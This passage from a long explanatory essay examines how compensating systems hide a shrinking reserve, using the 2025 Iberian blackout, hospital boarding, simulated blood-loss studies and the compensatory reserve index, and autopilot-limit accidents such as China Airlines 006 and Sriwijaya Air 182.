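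A smaller warning had come about 90 minutes earlier. Between 11:04 and 11:09, transmission voltage recovered by about 30 kV at some substations. Two sets of railway transformers near Zaragoza tripped, even though the transmission voltage there was within range. REE, the Spanish transmission operator, inferred that the transformers' owner had not adjusted the taps quickly enough.

Small solar installations were even harder to see. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that data from inverter manufacturers showed many of them tripping on overvoltage while the transmission voltage was acceptable. Grid operators couldn't monitor or control most of these systems, and the panel couldn't investigate them in depth. When a rooftop system trips, the house below it starts drawing from the grid, so an operator sees demand rise. The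 panel couldn't determine how much of the 317-megawatt increase came from lost solar power and how much was real demand.

Spain also left very little room between the highest normal operating voltage and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Its rules allowed the 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The margin was therefore zero or 5 kV, compared with 15 to 20 kV under a 420 kV limit. Some plants had protection set to trip earlier than the rules allowed. The official scale for grading incidents recorded no voltage violation in Spain because it counts only violations longer than 30 seconds. Voltage exceeded 110% of nominal for 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026) on the blog Gruizlegal.

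### How far the blackout fits the pattern

The operators, acting as the compensator, damped the oscillations but reduced the voltage margin, leaving generators across southern Spain closer to their trip settings. This meets the definition of displacement. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, estimated the effect using a reconstruction of the grid at 12:30. At one 400 kV substation near Seville, the grid could lose 1,268 megawatts of generation before voltage became uncontrollable. If the operators had reversed their line and reactor switching of the previous half-hour, that margin would have been 2,964 megawatts. The three large trips removed 2,010 megawatts in total, which was more than the first margin but less than the second.

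That comparison suggests the switching may have been decisive, but there are three reasons for caution. Endesa and Iberdrola, which own power stations and have an interest in who is blamed, commissioned Rouco's analysis. Reversing the switching would also have removed its damping effect. With the mix of power stations that ran two days later, when five gas-fired units were connected in Andalusia, the margin would have been 2,758 megawatts even with the switching.

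A compensator can be a person, so the case counts even though people took these measures by hand. It is weaker evidence about automation, though, because an operator can in principle weigh the side effects of each action. Automatic load shedding is a closer match. When frequency falls, it disconnects customers to bring demand back into line with generation. On 28 April it worked as designed, but many of the customers it disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, and the lines became more lightly loaded. As Bialek explains, disconnecting customers to support frequency therefore raised voltage further, and more generators tripped. The collapse was already well advanced when load shedding started.

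Displacement is only part of the explanation. ENTSO-E's panel found no single root cause, and several of the factors it identified involved too little compensation. Most renewable plants did not respond to voltage, and some conventional generators supplied the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that larger reactive reserves could have prevented the cascade. The voltage had also fallen back below 420 kV by 12:32, so the damping measures may have made the final rise more likely without starting it. Investigators still don't know why many of the generators tripped.

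Some warning signs were visible. Voltage had been unusually variable since about 9:00, and in recordings that Endesa supplied to EPRI, transmission operators discussed a shortage of voltage-controlling generators in the south. They could not see the voltages behind individual transformers or the state of small solar systems. Responsibility is still disputed. REE denies that it failed, and Spain's competition regulator opened proceedings against REE and several power companies in April 2026.

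### Hospital units and their margins

Load is harder to predict in a hospital than in a power grid, where an operator can calculate where reactive power will go. Hospital load moves through admission rules, phone calls and decisions about who gets a bed. Stephens and colleagues studied how emergency departments deal with other units, especially in *boarding*, the practice of keeping admitted patients in the emergency department because no other unit has taken them yet. They describe each unit as managing a *margin of manoeuvre*, a cushion of possible actions and extra resources for unexpected demands. This is close to reserve, as the term is used here.

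Units protected their margins in three ways. *Defensive* strategies restrict another unit or borrow its margin, and are the only kind designed to shift load onto other units. *Autonomous* strategies reorganise work within a unit, and *cooperative* strategies create a resource that several units share.

One intensive care unit delayed or refused patients from the emergency department until emergency staff had completed laboratory tests or intensive treatments, possibly because a policy required one nurse for every patient in the unit. Suppose the unit has ten nurses and ten patients when an eleventh patient needs a place. If the unit makes that patient wait, its ratio remains one to one, but an emergency department nurse who already has four patients now has a fifth, who is critically ill. Anyone who checks only the intensive care ratio will conclude that staffing is adequate. The delay may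 also harm the patient, since research cited by Stephens and colleagues found worse outcomes among critically ill patients whose transfer to intensive care was late.

A unit's defensive moves can provoke defensive moves by other units. One emergency department responded to slow admissions by moving patients into the corridors of inpatient wards without the wards' approval. Emergency departments also turn ambulances away, which some regions forbid because it sends the patients to neighbouring hospitals. Wards hide beds by keeping reservations they don't immediately need. Each move makes sense to the unit that makes it, but at best it shifts work and risk around while the hospital's total margin stays the same. At worst, units work at cross-purposes and the total margin shrinks.

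A study of the corridor practice found no worse outcomes for the patients. Moving load is not harmful in itself, and a ward may cope better with several patients in its corridor than an emergency department would with all of them. Stephens and colleagues think defensive strategies are generally bad for the whole system, but leave open whether some improve results overall. Their short paper gives a qualitative framework illustrated with cases and does not measure any unit's margin, so it shows how displacement happens in hospitals but not how often, or how much reserve it uses up.

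In a more cooperative arrangement, one emergency department gave up one of its five treatment areas to hold admitted patients, and the inpatient services agreed to staff it with their own nurses. The emergency department lost space but freed its staff, and the wards gained a buffer against bed shortages. The arrangement also made boarding visible, because the waiting patients had their own area and nurses.

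### People as absorbers of load

In most of these cases, the load ends up with staff. Emergency department staff care for patients whom other units have not accepted, and they often remain responsible for boarded patients even after authority over those patients has moved to intensive care. They also do the tests and treatments that the receiving unit wants finished before it takes a patient. Stephens and colleagues suggest that the culture of emergency medicine, which they sum up with the book title *Anyone, Anytime, Anything*, encourages departments to cope on their own, and that other units may come to treat them as the main place to send sudden demand.

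When a department copes alone, it also creates problems that a count of patients would miss. After budget cuts, inpatient psychiatric units delayed accepting patients, and one emergency department set up a sub-unit where a single nurse could monitor up to six of them. This required fewer staff but gave each nurse more patients to watch. The same department relaxed its standards for discharging mental health patients at weekends, when insurance rules made it hard to arrange admission. That freed beds but may have moved some of the risk to the patients and their families, whom no hospital indicator covers after discharge.

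Control-room staff did similar work in Spain. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage on the morning of the blackout. Connecting reactors helped steady the voltage until 12:32, so the number of actions was a measure of control effort. The switching also burdened operators, because the tools that help them foresee the effects of an action often run only every five or ten minutes, and EPRI warns that rapid switching can outpace these tools. In the final minute, operators had no time to decide which reactors to reconnect.

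People are useful for absorbing extra load because they can improvise when a procedure doesn't fit, whereas a tap changer can only step the voltage up or down. Their effort is also easier to overlook. A generator has a rated limit and a meter that records its output, but few organisations record how many tasks a nurse has postponed or how many extra patients they have taken on. Automated services can also shift load without it being recorded, as when one program's retries add to the work of another that is already overloaded.

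Stephens and colleagues suggest that a higher level of management could monitor how margin is distributed between units, especially where one unit has control and another has responsibility. They also warn that units might respond by gaming the system. Wards can already do this by hiding beds, since a ward that keeps a reservation it doesn't need appears to have less reserve than it really does.

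## How reserve runs out in a bleeding patient

When a person bleeds, the body automatically maintains blood pressure by cutting the flow to muscle, skin and gut. This protects the brain and heart at the expense of other tissues, much as a hospital ward that hides its free beds protects itself at the expense of the emergency department. Blood pressure is also one of the first things an ambulance crew measures.

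Doctors call shock *compensated* when some tissues already receive too little blood but blood pressure is still close to normal, and *decompensated* once the pressure falls as well. Convertino, Grudic and colleagues (2013) argue in *Estimation of individual-specific progression to impending cardiovascular instability using arterial waveforms* that the fall in pressure marks the start of decompensation, when the circulation has been under strain for some time, though many clinicians take it as the start of the problem. Gabbay, Fein and Drescher (2026), in *Cardiovascular reserve as an integrative physiological construct*, cite a review in which arterial pressure could stay normal until a patient had lost more than 30% of their blood, or more than 1.5 litres for an adult with five.

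### How the body holds its pressure

Mean arterial pressure is roughly a product of three quantities:

mean pressure ≈ heart rate × stroke volume × resistance

Stroke volume is the amount of blood the heart ejects with each beat. Resistance is the opposition to flow in the small arteries, and it rises when they narrow. Heart rate times stroke volume gives *cardiac output*, the total flow. After blood loss, the sequence is as follows:

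1. Less blood returns to the heart, so the heart fills less and ejects less with each beat.
2. Pressure dips slightly, and stretch sensors in the large arteries send fewer signals to the brain.
3. The brain releases the vagus nerve's brake on the heart and increases the activity of the sympathetic nerves.
4. The heart beats faster and harder, the small arteries narrow, and the veins push some of their stored blood back towards the heart.
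5. Hormones narrow the vessels further and help the body to retain fluid, which takes longer.

In the terms used for the heated house, pressure is the controlled variable, and heart rate and resistance are the control effort. Stroke volume is different because the body can't fully restore it without replacing the lost blood.

### Simulated bleeding

Researchers can't ethically bleed volunteers until they collapse, so they simulate blood loss with *lower-body negative pressure*. The volunteer lies with legs and hips inside an airtight chamber while a pump lowers the air pressure around them, which draws blood into the lower body and away from the heart. In the usual protocol, the suction increases to 15, 30, 45 and 60 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the unit of blood pressure) and then by 10 at a time, with five minutes at each level. The experimenter stops the suction when the volunteer's blood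 pressure drops steeply or the volunteer is about to faint, and the blood quickly returns toward the heart.

*Oxygen transport characterization of a human model of progressive hemorrhage* (Ward, Tiba and colleagues, 2010) gives approximate blood-loss equivalents for suction, taken from earlier work. Suction of 10–20 mmHg corresponds to losing 400–500 ml of blood, 20–40 mmHg to 500–1,000 ml, and anything stronger to more than a litre.

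The next table shows averages that Convertino and colleagues recorded in 101 volunteers. The first number in each pair is for people who reached suction of 70 mmHg or more ("high tolerance"), and the second is for people who could not complete the 60 mmHg level ("low tolerance"). The last two columns are calculated from the systolic (peak) and diastolic (lowest) pressures. *Pulse pressure* is the difference between them.

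| Suction (mmHg) | Heart rate (per minute) | Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Mean pressure (mmHg) | Pulse pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 / 70 | 129 / 132 | 93 / 95 | 54 / 56 |
| 15 | 65 / 71 | 130 / 131 | 94 / 94 | 54 / 55 |
| 30 | 70 / 77 | 127 / 125 | 94 / 92 | 50 / 49 |
| 45 | 79 / 88 | 124 / 116 | 94 / 88 | 45 / 42 |
| 60 | 97 / – | 117 / – | 91 / – | 39 / – |

In the high-tolerance group, mean pressure barely changed between rest and 60 mmHg, although stroke volume fell by about 47 ml. If we assume the heart ejected 90 ml per beat at rest, it was ejecting 43 ml at 60 mmHg. With heart rate and resistance unchanged, mean pressure would have fallen from 93 to about 45 mmHg. The faster heartbeat limited the fall in cardiac output to 28%, and a rise of about 36% in resistance offset nearly all of that fall's effect on pressure.

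Pulse pressure fell by more than a quarter over the same range. It depends heavily on stroke volume, and the body defends it much less well than it defends mean pressure. *The European guideline on management of major bleeding and coagulopathy following trauma* recommends assessing the severity of shock with pulse pressure, the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic pressure), or both. But pulse pressure was nearly the same in the two groups up to 30 mmHg, so it was a better guide to how much blood had left the chest than to how much more a person could lose.

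### What the tissues showed first

Ward and colleagues measured what happened in the tissues of 20 healthy volunteers. Because people collapsed at different levels of suction, the researchers expressed each result as a percentage of the most suction that person could tolerate.

The density of working capillaries under the tongue had already fallen at 20% of tolerance. Oxygen saturation in the forearm muscle had fallen by the 60% mark, and the muscle had become more acidic by the 80% mark. Mean arterial pressure also drifted down, but it stayed within the clinically normal range until 100%, the point of collapse.

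The tissues compensated too, by taking more oxygen from the blood that still reached them. Blood arriving at the forearm was at least 97% saturated with oxygen throughout. Blood leaving it was 74% saturated at rest and 51% at collapse, so the share of oxygen extracted rose from about a quarter to nearly a half. This kept the body's total oxygen consumption steady and its lactate almost steady. Lactate was just under 1 millimole per litre at both rest and collapse, with a temporary rise to 1.1 at 60% of tolerance. Doctors use lactate to detect oxygen shortage, but a normal result here meant only that extraction had not yet reached its limit.

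Ward and colleagues therefore concluded that their volunteers never entered shock in the strict sense, where oxygen delivery falls below what the tissues consume. The suction experiments cover only the compensated stage and the first moments of collapse, so they can't show what happens to a patient who stays collapsed. One of the researchers had co-founded a company with rights to the muscle sensor, but the earliest signal came from the microscope under the tongue.

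Checking the tissue instead of blood pressure doesn't always help. Clinicians press on a patient's skin and time how long the colour takes to return, expecting a delay when blood flow is poor. *Capillary refill time paradoxically decreases in a blood loss shock model* reports that the colour returned faster in simulated blood loss.

### The collapse

When pressure does fall, it falls in two stages. In *The physiology of blood loss and shock*, Schiller, Howard and Convertino timed both stages in 172 volunteers. After about 15 minutes of suction in the low-tolerance group and 24 minutes in the high-tolerance group, resistance suddenly dropped and mean pressure fell from about 94 mmHg to the mid-80s. That is still enough to supply the brain, and the volunteers felt nothing unusual for another 47 seconds in the low-tolerance group and 101 seconds in the high-tolerance group.

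Then the heart slowed abruptly as activity fell in the sympathetic nerves that had been driving it. Mean pressure dropped to about 60 mmHg, and symptoms of fainting followed within ten seconds. Real bleeding can end the same way. In 1944, Barcroft and colleagues drew 1,080 ml of blood from a volunteer. His heart rate then fell below 60 and his systolic pressure below 40 before he fainted.

Schiller and colleagues interpret the slowing as a "last ditch effort", because a slower heart has more time to fill and does less work. They attribute the first stage to waste products from oxygen-starved muscle, which widen the vessels. This explanation is less secure, and it relies partly on unpublished nerve recordings. Ward and colleagues found that muscle became more acidic near the end, which is consistent with it, but they found no lasting rise in blood lactate.

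Either way, the circulation does worse than a boiler that has reached its maximum and keeps delivering 6 kilowatts. It behaves more like the boiler whose drain freezes. The compensator cuts its own output when the disturbance is greatest, so the decline is much steeper than the slow blood loss that causes it.

### Why one threshold fails

About two-thirds of the people tested in this laboratory have high tolerance, and the rest have low tolerance. Schiller and colleagues show recordings from one person of each kind. The person with low tolerance collapsed at 30 mmHg of suction, equivalent to losing about 450 ml of blood, roughly the volume of a blood donation, while the person with high tolerance was still compensating at the equivalent of 1,200 ml.

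The first person's trace looked calmer, with even pressure waves from one beat to the next, while the second person's pressure rose and fell in slow, pronounced swings. Such swings come from bursts of sympathetic activity, and several studies from the laboratory associate them with higher tolerance. A nurse who looked only for a steady line would have worried about the second person, although the first was in more danger.

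Ordinary vital signs barely distinguished the groups early on. At 15 mmHg, their average systolic pressures were 130 and 131. Average age, height and weight were also similar. Yet the low-tolerance group lasted an average of 16.2 minutes and the high-tolerance group 25.9. Sex is somewhat informative because women generally tolerate a loss of central blood volume less well than men, according to *Sex comparisons in muscle sympathetic nerve activity and arterial pressure oscillations*.

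A fixed alarm threshold therefore goes off too late for some people or too early for others. Common markers of shock include a systolic pressure below 90 and a heart rate above 120. At the 45 mmHg level, the low-tolerance group averaged a systolic pressure of 116 and a heart rate of 88, yet none of them would complete the next level. An alarm sensitive enough to catch them, such as one set at a heart rate of 85, would also go off for many high-tolerance volunteers, whose heart rate averaged 97 at 60 mmHg and who could still go further.

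Medication makes heart rate harder to interpret. In a small experiment with eleven volunteers, propranolol, a drug that blocks sympathetic signals to the heart, greatly reduced the usual rise in heart rate and markedly lowered tolerance in both groups. A patient on such a drug can have a reassuring pulse because the drug is blocking part of the body's compensatory response.

### A number for what is left

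The *compensatory reserve measurement* is an attempt to estimate how close a particular person is to collapse. Convertino and colleagues define their version, the compensatory reserve index, as

reserve = 1 − (blood lost so far) / (blood loss at which this person collapses)

A value of 1 means a full reserve and 0 means imminent collapse. Neither volume is known for a real patient. In the suction experiments, the researchers assume that blood loss is proportional to suction, so the unknown constant cancels:

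reserve = 1 − (current suction) / (suction at which this person collapses)

At 45 mmHg, someone who will collapse at 60 has a reserve of 0.25, and someone who will collapse at 90 has a reserve of 0.5. The experimenters can calculate the reserve only once they know the pressure at which the person collapsed. The algorithm is meant to estimate it before the collapse.

Its input is the *arterial waveform*, the rise and fall of pressure within each heartbeat, which a cuff or light sensor on the finger can record. *State-of-the-art monitoring in treatment of dengue shock syndrome* explains that the wave the heart ejects carries information about cardiac output, and the wave the vessels reflect carries information about resistance. The waveform's shape therefore depends on several compensating mechanisms at once. Convertino and colleagues found no single feature of the wave that was sufficient.

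To build the index, the researchers brought 100 of their 201 volunteers to collapse and labelled each stretch of waveform with the reserve remaining. The algorithm compares the waveform of a new person's last 32 heartbeats with these labelled stretches and returns the reserve value of the closest match. It doesn't need the person's age, sex or weight. A bedside display turns amber at 0.6 and red at 0.3.

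### Tests in volunteers and baboons

The other 101 volunteers served as the test. Average times in minutes were:

| | Low tolerance | High tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Index reaches 0.6 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Index reaches 0.3 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Collapse | 16.2 | 25.9 |

The index fell sooner in people who collapsed sooner. Stroke volume fell by about 0.8 ml per mmHg of suction in both groups, so it tracked the loss but was little help in predicting how much loss each person could tolerate.

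The index was less exact than its scale suggests. The display turned red 4.8 minutes before collapse in the low-tolerance group and 10.5 minutes before it in the high-tolerance group. Part of that gap is expected, since 30% of a large reserve lasts longer than 30% of a small one. But if reserve had fallen in a straight line, the high-tolerance group would have reached 0.3 at about 18 minutes, not 15.4, so the algorithm underestimated how much they had left. At collapse the index averaged 0.10 and 0.13 in the two groups instead of zero. Convertino and colleagues suspect that people collapsed too soon after each step in suction for the algorithm to catch up, since it uses 32 heartbeats of data, which take 21 seconds to collect at 90 beats a minute.

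A study that included real blood loss provides stronger evidence than one that used only suction. Hinojosa-Laborde and colleagues, whose results Gabbay and colleagues summarise, removed up to 25% of the blood of 13 baboons in four steps and also exposed them to matched levels of suction. The index fell similarly in both conditions, with a correlation of 0.96. It also had a higher *specificity* than stroke volume, meaning that it raised false alarms in a smaller share of the cases without impending collapse.

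*Superiority of compensatory reserve measurement compared with the Shock index* tested 172 volunteers. The reserve measure reached its 40% threshold at about 40 mmHg of suction, while the shock index did not reach its threshold of 0.9 until about 60 mmHg. At 45 mmHg, the shock index did not differ between tolerance groups.

The earlier warning depends partly on where the researchers set the two thresholds. A shock-index alarm set at 0.7 would also have gone off earlier, but with more false alarms. A fairer comparison is the *area under the curve*, which covers all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen case of impending collapse above a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reserve measure scored 0.95 and the shock index 0.91. The advantage is real but much smaller than the difference in timing suggests, and the shock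 index requires only a pulse reading and a blood pressure cuff.

A Mayo Clinic group independently built a second algorithm, which gave nearly the same result as the first in 191 volunteers (0.93 against 0.92), so the findings are unlikely to be a quirk of one company's software. The test again used suction on healthy volunteers, so it doesn't show that either algorithm works on injured people.

### Injured patients

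The library contains few examples of the people who most need the measurement, because the volunteers were healthy, rested and free of pain. Ward and colleagues warn that tissue injury could complicate the response, and they note that their experiment did not include low blood oxygen, which is common after chest injuries. Age and chronic illness also shrink the reserve.

Clinical results are mixed. *Compensatory reserve index*, a prospective study at one major trauma centre, followed 89 patients and recorded who needed an urgent intervention for bleeding. By Gabbay and colleagues' account, the index had an area under the curve of 0.83, against 0.62 for systolic pressure. In a larger study by Latimer and colleagues, which covered 696 injured patients on their way to hospital, the order was reversed:

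| Measure | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Systolic pressure | 0.74 |
| Shock index | 0.72 |
| Reserve index | 0.65 |

The second study counted a patient as having haemorrhagic shock if they received blood products before arrival or within four hours of it. This definition may have favoured blood pressure over the index. *Identifying Trigger Cues for Hospital Blood Transfusions Based on Ensemble Learning Methods* notes that the decision to transfuse before hospital relies on arbitrary vital-sign thresholds, so low pressure can prompt the transfusion that it then appears to predict. But the same bias could have affected the smaller study, where the index did better. Poor signals from cold or moving fingers may also have weakened the index's results, since the algorithm needs a clean waveform. Even if these explanations are right, the index remains unproven for use in ambulances.

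Reviewers have read more into these data than they support. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Diagnostics Using Photoplethysmography (PPG)* cites the ambulance study as showing that the index can identify haemorrhagic shock before traditional signs appear, but also reports that the index was less prognostic than systolic pressure and the shock index. An association with later transfusion doesn't show that the index detects shock before those signs appear.

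*Compensatory reserve detects subclinical shock with more expeditious prediction* followed 205 trauma patients and favoured the reserve measure over blood pressure and lactate. It counted reserve as abnormal below 60%, which is an early-warning level, but systolic pressure only below 90 mmHg, which is a late sign. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as the one with the shock index.

Many of the favourable results come from people with a stake in them. The 201-volunteer study has four authors, three of whom co-founded the company behind the index, and two of those three developed the algorithm. The software is proprietary, which makes outside checks difficult. Gabbay, who led the most critical review, invented a competing index and has taken part in efforts to commercialise it. In a study of 71 trauma patients, his index predicted later haemorrhage less well than lactate did (0.82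 against 0.88), though only five patients developed such a haemorrhage. Lactate predicted haemorrhage well in these patients but rose only slightly and briefly in volunteers, which shows how far the two groups can differ.

Gabbay and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2026 and found limited independent validation of reserve measures and no evidence that using them to guide care improves patients' outcomes. Studies published in 2026, such as *Validation of a Wearable Photoplethysmography-Based Sensor for Compensatory Reserve Measurement Monitoring* and *Experimental evaluation of a real-time implementation of compensatory reserve measurement*, tested better hardware and faster software, but still only in simulated haemorrhage. A more accurate warning helps only if it leads someone to give blood or operate sooner, and if false alarms don't take those resources from other patients.

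### What carries over to machines

The definition of reserve also applies well to automated systems. It compares the load with the limit of the particular system, not an average for all systems. The physiology also gives a reason to look at several kinds of effort together, because a drug in a patient or a disabled component in a machine can keep any one of them low.

The method of estimating reserve is much harder to transfer. Recordings from 100 people could be useful for the next 101 because their hearts, vessels and reflexes all work in broadly the same way. Two cloud services may share almost nothing, and engineers may change either of them every week. A library of one service's behaviour near collapse would be little help in estimating the other's reserve, and might soon be out of date even for the first. Large fleets of identical equipment, such as one model of cooling unit, are more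 like patients, but the trauma results suggest that a library built from new units in good condition may fail on worn ones.

Unlike doctors, engineers can often measure reserve directly, by reading a valve position or counting spare machines, and they can drive a copy of the system to failure without hurting anyone. But they can't assume a machine will fail in a set order, as human circulation tends to, with the vessels widening and then the heart slowing. A machine at its limit may hold its maximum output, shut down to protect itself, or start to work backwards as the tap changers did, depending on its design.

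## When automation reaches its limit in aircraft and process plants

When an autopilot reaches its limit, it either holds its maximum correction or disconnects, and the pilots have to deal with what it can no longer correct. Until then, the autopilot keeps the aircraft on its path, so the pilots see little of the growing disturbance. At the limit, they have to work out what is wrong with an aircraft that is already leaving its path. Operators of process plants face the same *handover problem* when a controller runs out of valve travel or pump speed.

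Taking over can also make the situation worse. Suppose uneven engine thrust pushes an aircraft into a roll with 10 units of force, and the autopilot can oppose it with 9. The remaining 1 unit rolls the aircraft slowly. If the pilot disconnects the autopilot and doesn't hold the control wheel where the autopilot had it, all 10 units act at once.

### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board was cruising at 41,000 feet on its way from Taipei to Los Angeles. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight recorder data to reconstruct what happened next. In light turbulence, an automatic system reduced thrust on all four engines and then increased it again. The outer right engine did not speed up with the others, and about 90 seconds later it flamed out, meaning combustion stopped.

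An aircraft with more thrust on the left than on the right turns and rolls to the right. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, the hinged surface on the tail fin. This autopilot could not move the rudder. It could only use panels on the wings, up to the equivalent of 22.9 degrees of control wheel. The wheel turned as the autopilot worked, so the recorded wheel angle directly measures control effort.

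| Time | Wheel angle (left) | Share of autopilot's limit | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | about 0° | about 0% | about level |
| 10:12:30 | 7° | 31% | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° | 87% | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° | 100% | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | near the limit | about 100% | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° | 96% | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20°, autopilot disconnected | – | 64° right |

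In the two and a half minutes before the autopilot reached its limit, the wings stayed within a few degrees of level and even tilted slightly away from the failed engine. The autopilot stayed engaged for another 67 seconds, at or near its limit, while the aircraft rolled toward the failed engine.

Correcting with the wings alone also made the aircraft fly slightly sideways, which increased drag and reduced airspeed. Control surfaces produce less force at lower airspeeds, about a fifth less at 225 knots than at 250. In the thermostat notation, the disturbance d was growing while the effectiveness g was shrinking.

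The captain, who knew the engine had failed, was watching the airspeed fall. He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, and the wheel returned to centre within three or four seconds. The aircraft rolled through a full circle, pitched almost 70 degrees nose-down and fell more than 30,000 feet. In cloud, the pilots did not believe their attitude instruments, which show bank and pitch. They regained control at about 9,500 feet, after leaving the cloud. Two people suffered serious injuries, and the aircraft lost parts of its tail.

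The autopilot reached its limit while the aircraft still had plenty of reserve. According to Boeing's training manual, rudder trim (a setting that holds the rudder at an angle) could balance a failed outer engine even with the other three at maximum continuous thrust. The recorder shows no rudder correction before the loss of control.

### The Board's finding and Norman's reply

The Board found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, and wrote in its analysis that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". Only the airspeed and the turning wheel showed the trend, and the wheel was not part of the captain's regular instrument scan. The Board thought he would probably have been more alert to the growing forces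 if he had been flying by hand. The report made no new safety recommendations.

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman uses the same accident to argue that the design was at fault. He asks readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. From the captain's point of view, the flying is automated in both cases. But a first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the captain would have started looking for the reason. Norman concludes that missing feedback caused the trouble, not automation itself.

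He supports this with an accident that involved no automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly from a heart attack. The first officer did not notice because this captain rarely answered callouts. In a United Airlines simulator study of subtle incapacitation, a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Handing control to a person therefore doesn't guarantee feedback either, because that person may not talk.

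Norman and the Board agree on most of what happened, but Norman overstates how little the crew knew. He says they were unaware of the developing problem and had too little time once the autopilot reached its limit. The crew knew about the engine problem, and the Board counted more than three minutes between the loss of thrust and the loss of control. Crews on two earlier flights of the same aircraft had lost thrust on the same engine and continued safely.

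The timeline suggests that masking and inattention explain different parts of the accident. Masking is the better explanation until 10:13:43, because the bank looked harmless and only the wheel showed how much the autopilot was correcting. After 10:13:58, the attitude indicator showed a growing right bank for 52 seconds, directly beside the airspeed indicator that the captain was watching, so inattention explains this period better. If someone had remarked on the wheel at 10:13:10, the captain would have had another 100 seconds to act.

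In another of Norman's cases, feedback worked. The crew of a three-engine jet reported in 1987 that their second officer had noticed fuel dropping in a tank that should not have been feeding the engines. While he went to look at the wing from the cabin, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. They disconnected the autopilot, and the aircraft began to roll. A leak had left it about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been correcting for this without alerting the crew. All three crew members could have seen the wheel earlier, but nobody reacted to it until the fuel gauge made them suspicious.

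### Ice at Roselawn

An aircraft can also lose its margin unseen without clear evidence that automation hid the loss. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996) covers American Eagle flight 4184, an ATR 72 propeller aircraft that crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, on 31 October 1994, killing all 68 people on board. While the aircraft circled in freezing drizzle and rain, a ridge of ice formed on the wing behind the inflatable boots that break ice off the front edge. The airflow separated behind the ridge and forced the ailerons, the hinged panels that roll the aircraft, out of position. According to *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, a summary by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the autopilot was engaged when the roll began and then disconnected.

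In its 43 findings, which it later revised in part (NTSB, 2002), the Board described a danger that the crew could not detect, but it did not say that the autopilot masked the ice. If the pilots had been able to see the ridge, or had some other sign of an unsafe condition, they would probably have left the area. Instead, they suddenly needed 60 pounds of force on the wheel to keep the wings level. The Board judged that a crew without warning or training would most likely fail to recover in time.

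A display of autopilot effort would have helped only if the effort had been rising beforehand. In a table of automation accidents in *Automation in Aviation*, Gawron (2019) describes the ailerons as deflecting suddenly, just after the crew retracted the flaps. If the effort had not been rising before that movement, the display would have looked normal until the autopilot disconnected.

France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, disagreed with the NTSB about how much warning the crew had. The BEA held that the airline and its crews had been told that the autopilot might disconnect and the aircraft might roll in icing beyond the certified range. It blamed the crew for staying in the icing. The NTSB found that the crew had no reason to expect what happened. The certification standard covered droplets with an average diameter of up to 50 microns, but some droplets near Roselawn measured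 2,000 microns.

The manufacturer's main change to the aircraft was to extend the boots that remove ice from the wings. On the ATR 72, they went from covering 7% of the wing's width from front to back to covering 12.5%. Operators had fitted the larger boots to every American ATR by June 1995. The larger boots increase the safety margin even when the pilot isn't watching for ice.

### Sriwijaya Air 182

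Sriwijaya Air flight 182, a Boeing 737-500, crashed on 9 January 2021, killing all 62 people on board, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Boeing 737-524 (WL) PK-CLC, Saturday 9 January 2021*. This accident is closer to the China Airlines case, because uneven thrust again pushed an autopilot to its limit. AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021* (2022) reproduces long passages from the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

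1. During the climb, the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, had to reduce power.
2. The right thrust lever did not move, because of friction or binding in its mechanism. The autothrottle pulled the left lever back further to compensate.
3. Airspeed settled at about 238 knots, but the engines were now pushing unevenly and turning the aircraft to the left.
4. The autopilot, which was making a right turn, countered this by turning the control wheel to the right.
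5. When its correction was no longer enough, the right turn flattened out and became a left bank.

The autothrottle maintained the airspeed by creating a disturbance that the autopilot had to cancel. The left engine eventually fell to about 34% speed while the right stayed near 92%, according to TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022). A similar combination had caused the crash of a Tarom Airbus A310 near Bucharest in 1995. In Gawron's account, one throttle jammed at take-off power while the other slowly moved to idle.

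The 737 had a monitor that was supposed to disconnect the autothrottle when the engines' thrust differed too much and the spoilers, wing panels that help roll the aircraft, had moved by at least 2.5 degrees. In effect, it detected when the autopilot was compensating heavily. KNKT calculated that the spoilers had reached about 3.7 degrees by 07:39:40, when the monitor should have disconnected the autothrottle. It did so 30 seconds later, after the aircraft had rolled out of control.

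Investigators thought the spoiler signal might have been reading too low, though they could not determine why. If it was low by little more than 1.2 degrees, the autopilot could not have moved the spoilers far enough to bring the signal up to the 2.5 degrees the monitor required. The autopilot's limit may therefore have kept the monitor from acting. The autothrottle disconnected only when the control wheel moved past the furthest position the autopilot could reach.

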